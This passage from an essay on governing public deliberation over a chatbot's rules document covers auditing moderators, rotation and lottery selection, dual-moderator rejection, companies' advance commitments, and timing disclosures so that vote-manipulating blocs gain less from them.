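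An outside auditor can check the moderators, ideally by reading everything they rejected. In the 2023 experiment, moderators removed 852 statements. If 5% of the removals had been unfair, an auditor who read 100 at random would almost certainly have found at least one. But if a moderator had removed two statements to help a friend, the auditor would have had only about a 22% chance of finding either. Reading all 852 at a minute each would take about 14 hours, which is little time to spend on a document that governs a widely used chatbot.

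The auditor's independence matters as much as the audit method. The Wikimedia Foundation hired an outside expert, a native speaker of Serbo-Croatian, to assess Croatian Wikipedia, but only after volunteers had moved to ban the group's leader. Smallbones reports that the expert warned that the banned administrators might return with new accounts, and saw the case as evidence of a significant weakness in the governance of Wikipedia as a whole. Auditing has to start before a round opens, and someone other than the convener should be able to appoint and dismiss the auditor.

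Outside intervention can also draw accusations of bias. After the Foundation banned seven Chinese editors and removed the administrator powers of 12 others, pro-Beijing editors called the action "well-calculated suppression", according to ThePrint's *Wikimedians of Mainland China*. An auditor can answer such accusations only by publishing its reasons, which the Foundation did not do for the Serbian bans. Publishing them may be unsafe when they would identify the people who complained.

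Rotating moderators limits how long any of them can favour one side. But the Croatian group got in during a change of leadership, so rotation can help a bloc if the outgoing moderators choose their successors or nobody else wants the job. Drawing new moderators by lot, a few at a time, avoids both problems.

Conveners can also require two moderators to agree before a statement is rejected. Suppose two of ten moderators belong to a bloc. If one randomly chosen moderator handles each statement, a rival's statement has a 20% chance of reaching a member of the bloc, who can reject it. If two randomly chosen moderators must agree to reject it, the chance that both belong to the bloc is about 2%. However, requiring agreement also lets more junk through, which wastes some of the participants' time.

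Advance commitments limit the company's discretion. Before voting starts, the company can announce the threshold, the moderation rules, which parts of the document are open to change and when it will respond. Otherwise it can wait for the result and then find a principle that justifies ignoring it. It can also promise to adopt each result or publish a reason for refusing it, from a list of grounds fixed in advance. Safety would have to be on the list, and the company could interpret it too broadly, but the auditor could at least compare one refusal with another. This is more realistic than a promise to adopt whatever wins, which would make manipulation far more rewarding and remove the last chance to stop it. Such a promise might not hold anyway. President Macron's promise to pass on the French climate convention's proposals without filters did not.

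The commitments should cover what happens after the text is final. OpenAI has pledged that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never intentionally use system messages to compromise objectivity, which is the kind of promise the Grok case shows is needed. It has also published tests of whether its models follow the Model Spec, and acknowledges that they do not yet follow it fully. An outside group could ask a chatbot the same questions every day and look for sudden changes. This would catch a crude edit quickly, but could miss a slow drift or a change on an untested subject.

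This openness also helps attackers, who can read whatever auditors can. One simulation of fake raters on Community Notes used X's public data. A bloc can learn from a published threshold how many votes it needs, and from published votes which accounts to imitate in the next round. Under the 2025 executive order, suppliers could show compliance by disclosing system prompts and specifications, so documents meant to make a company accountable to the public can also help an official check whether it has obeyed.

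A convener can reduce this drawback by timing what it publishes. It has to publish the counting rule and its commitments at the start so that others can hold it to them. It can publish the votes after the round closes. It can keep its methods for detecting fake participants secret for longer if the auditor has full access to them and reports how many accounts were removed and how those accounts had voted.
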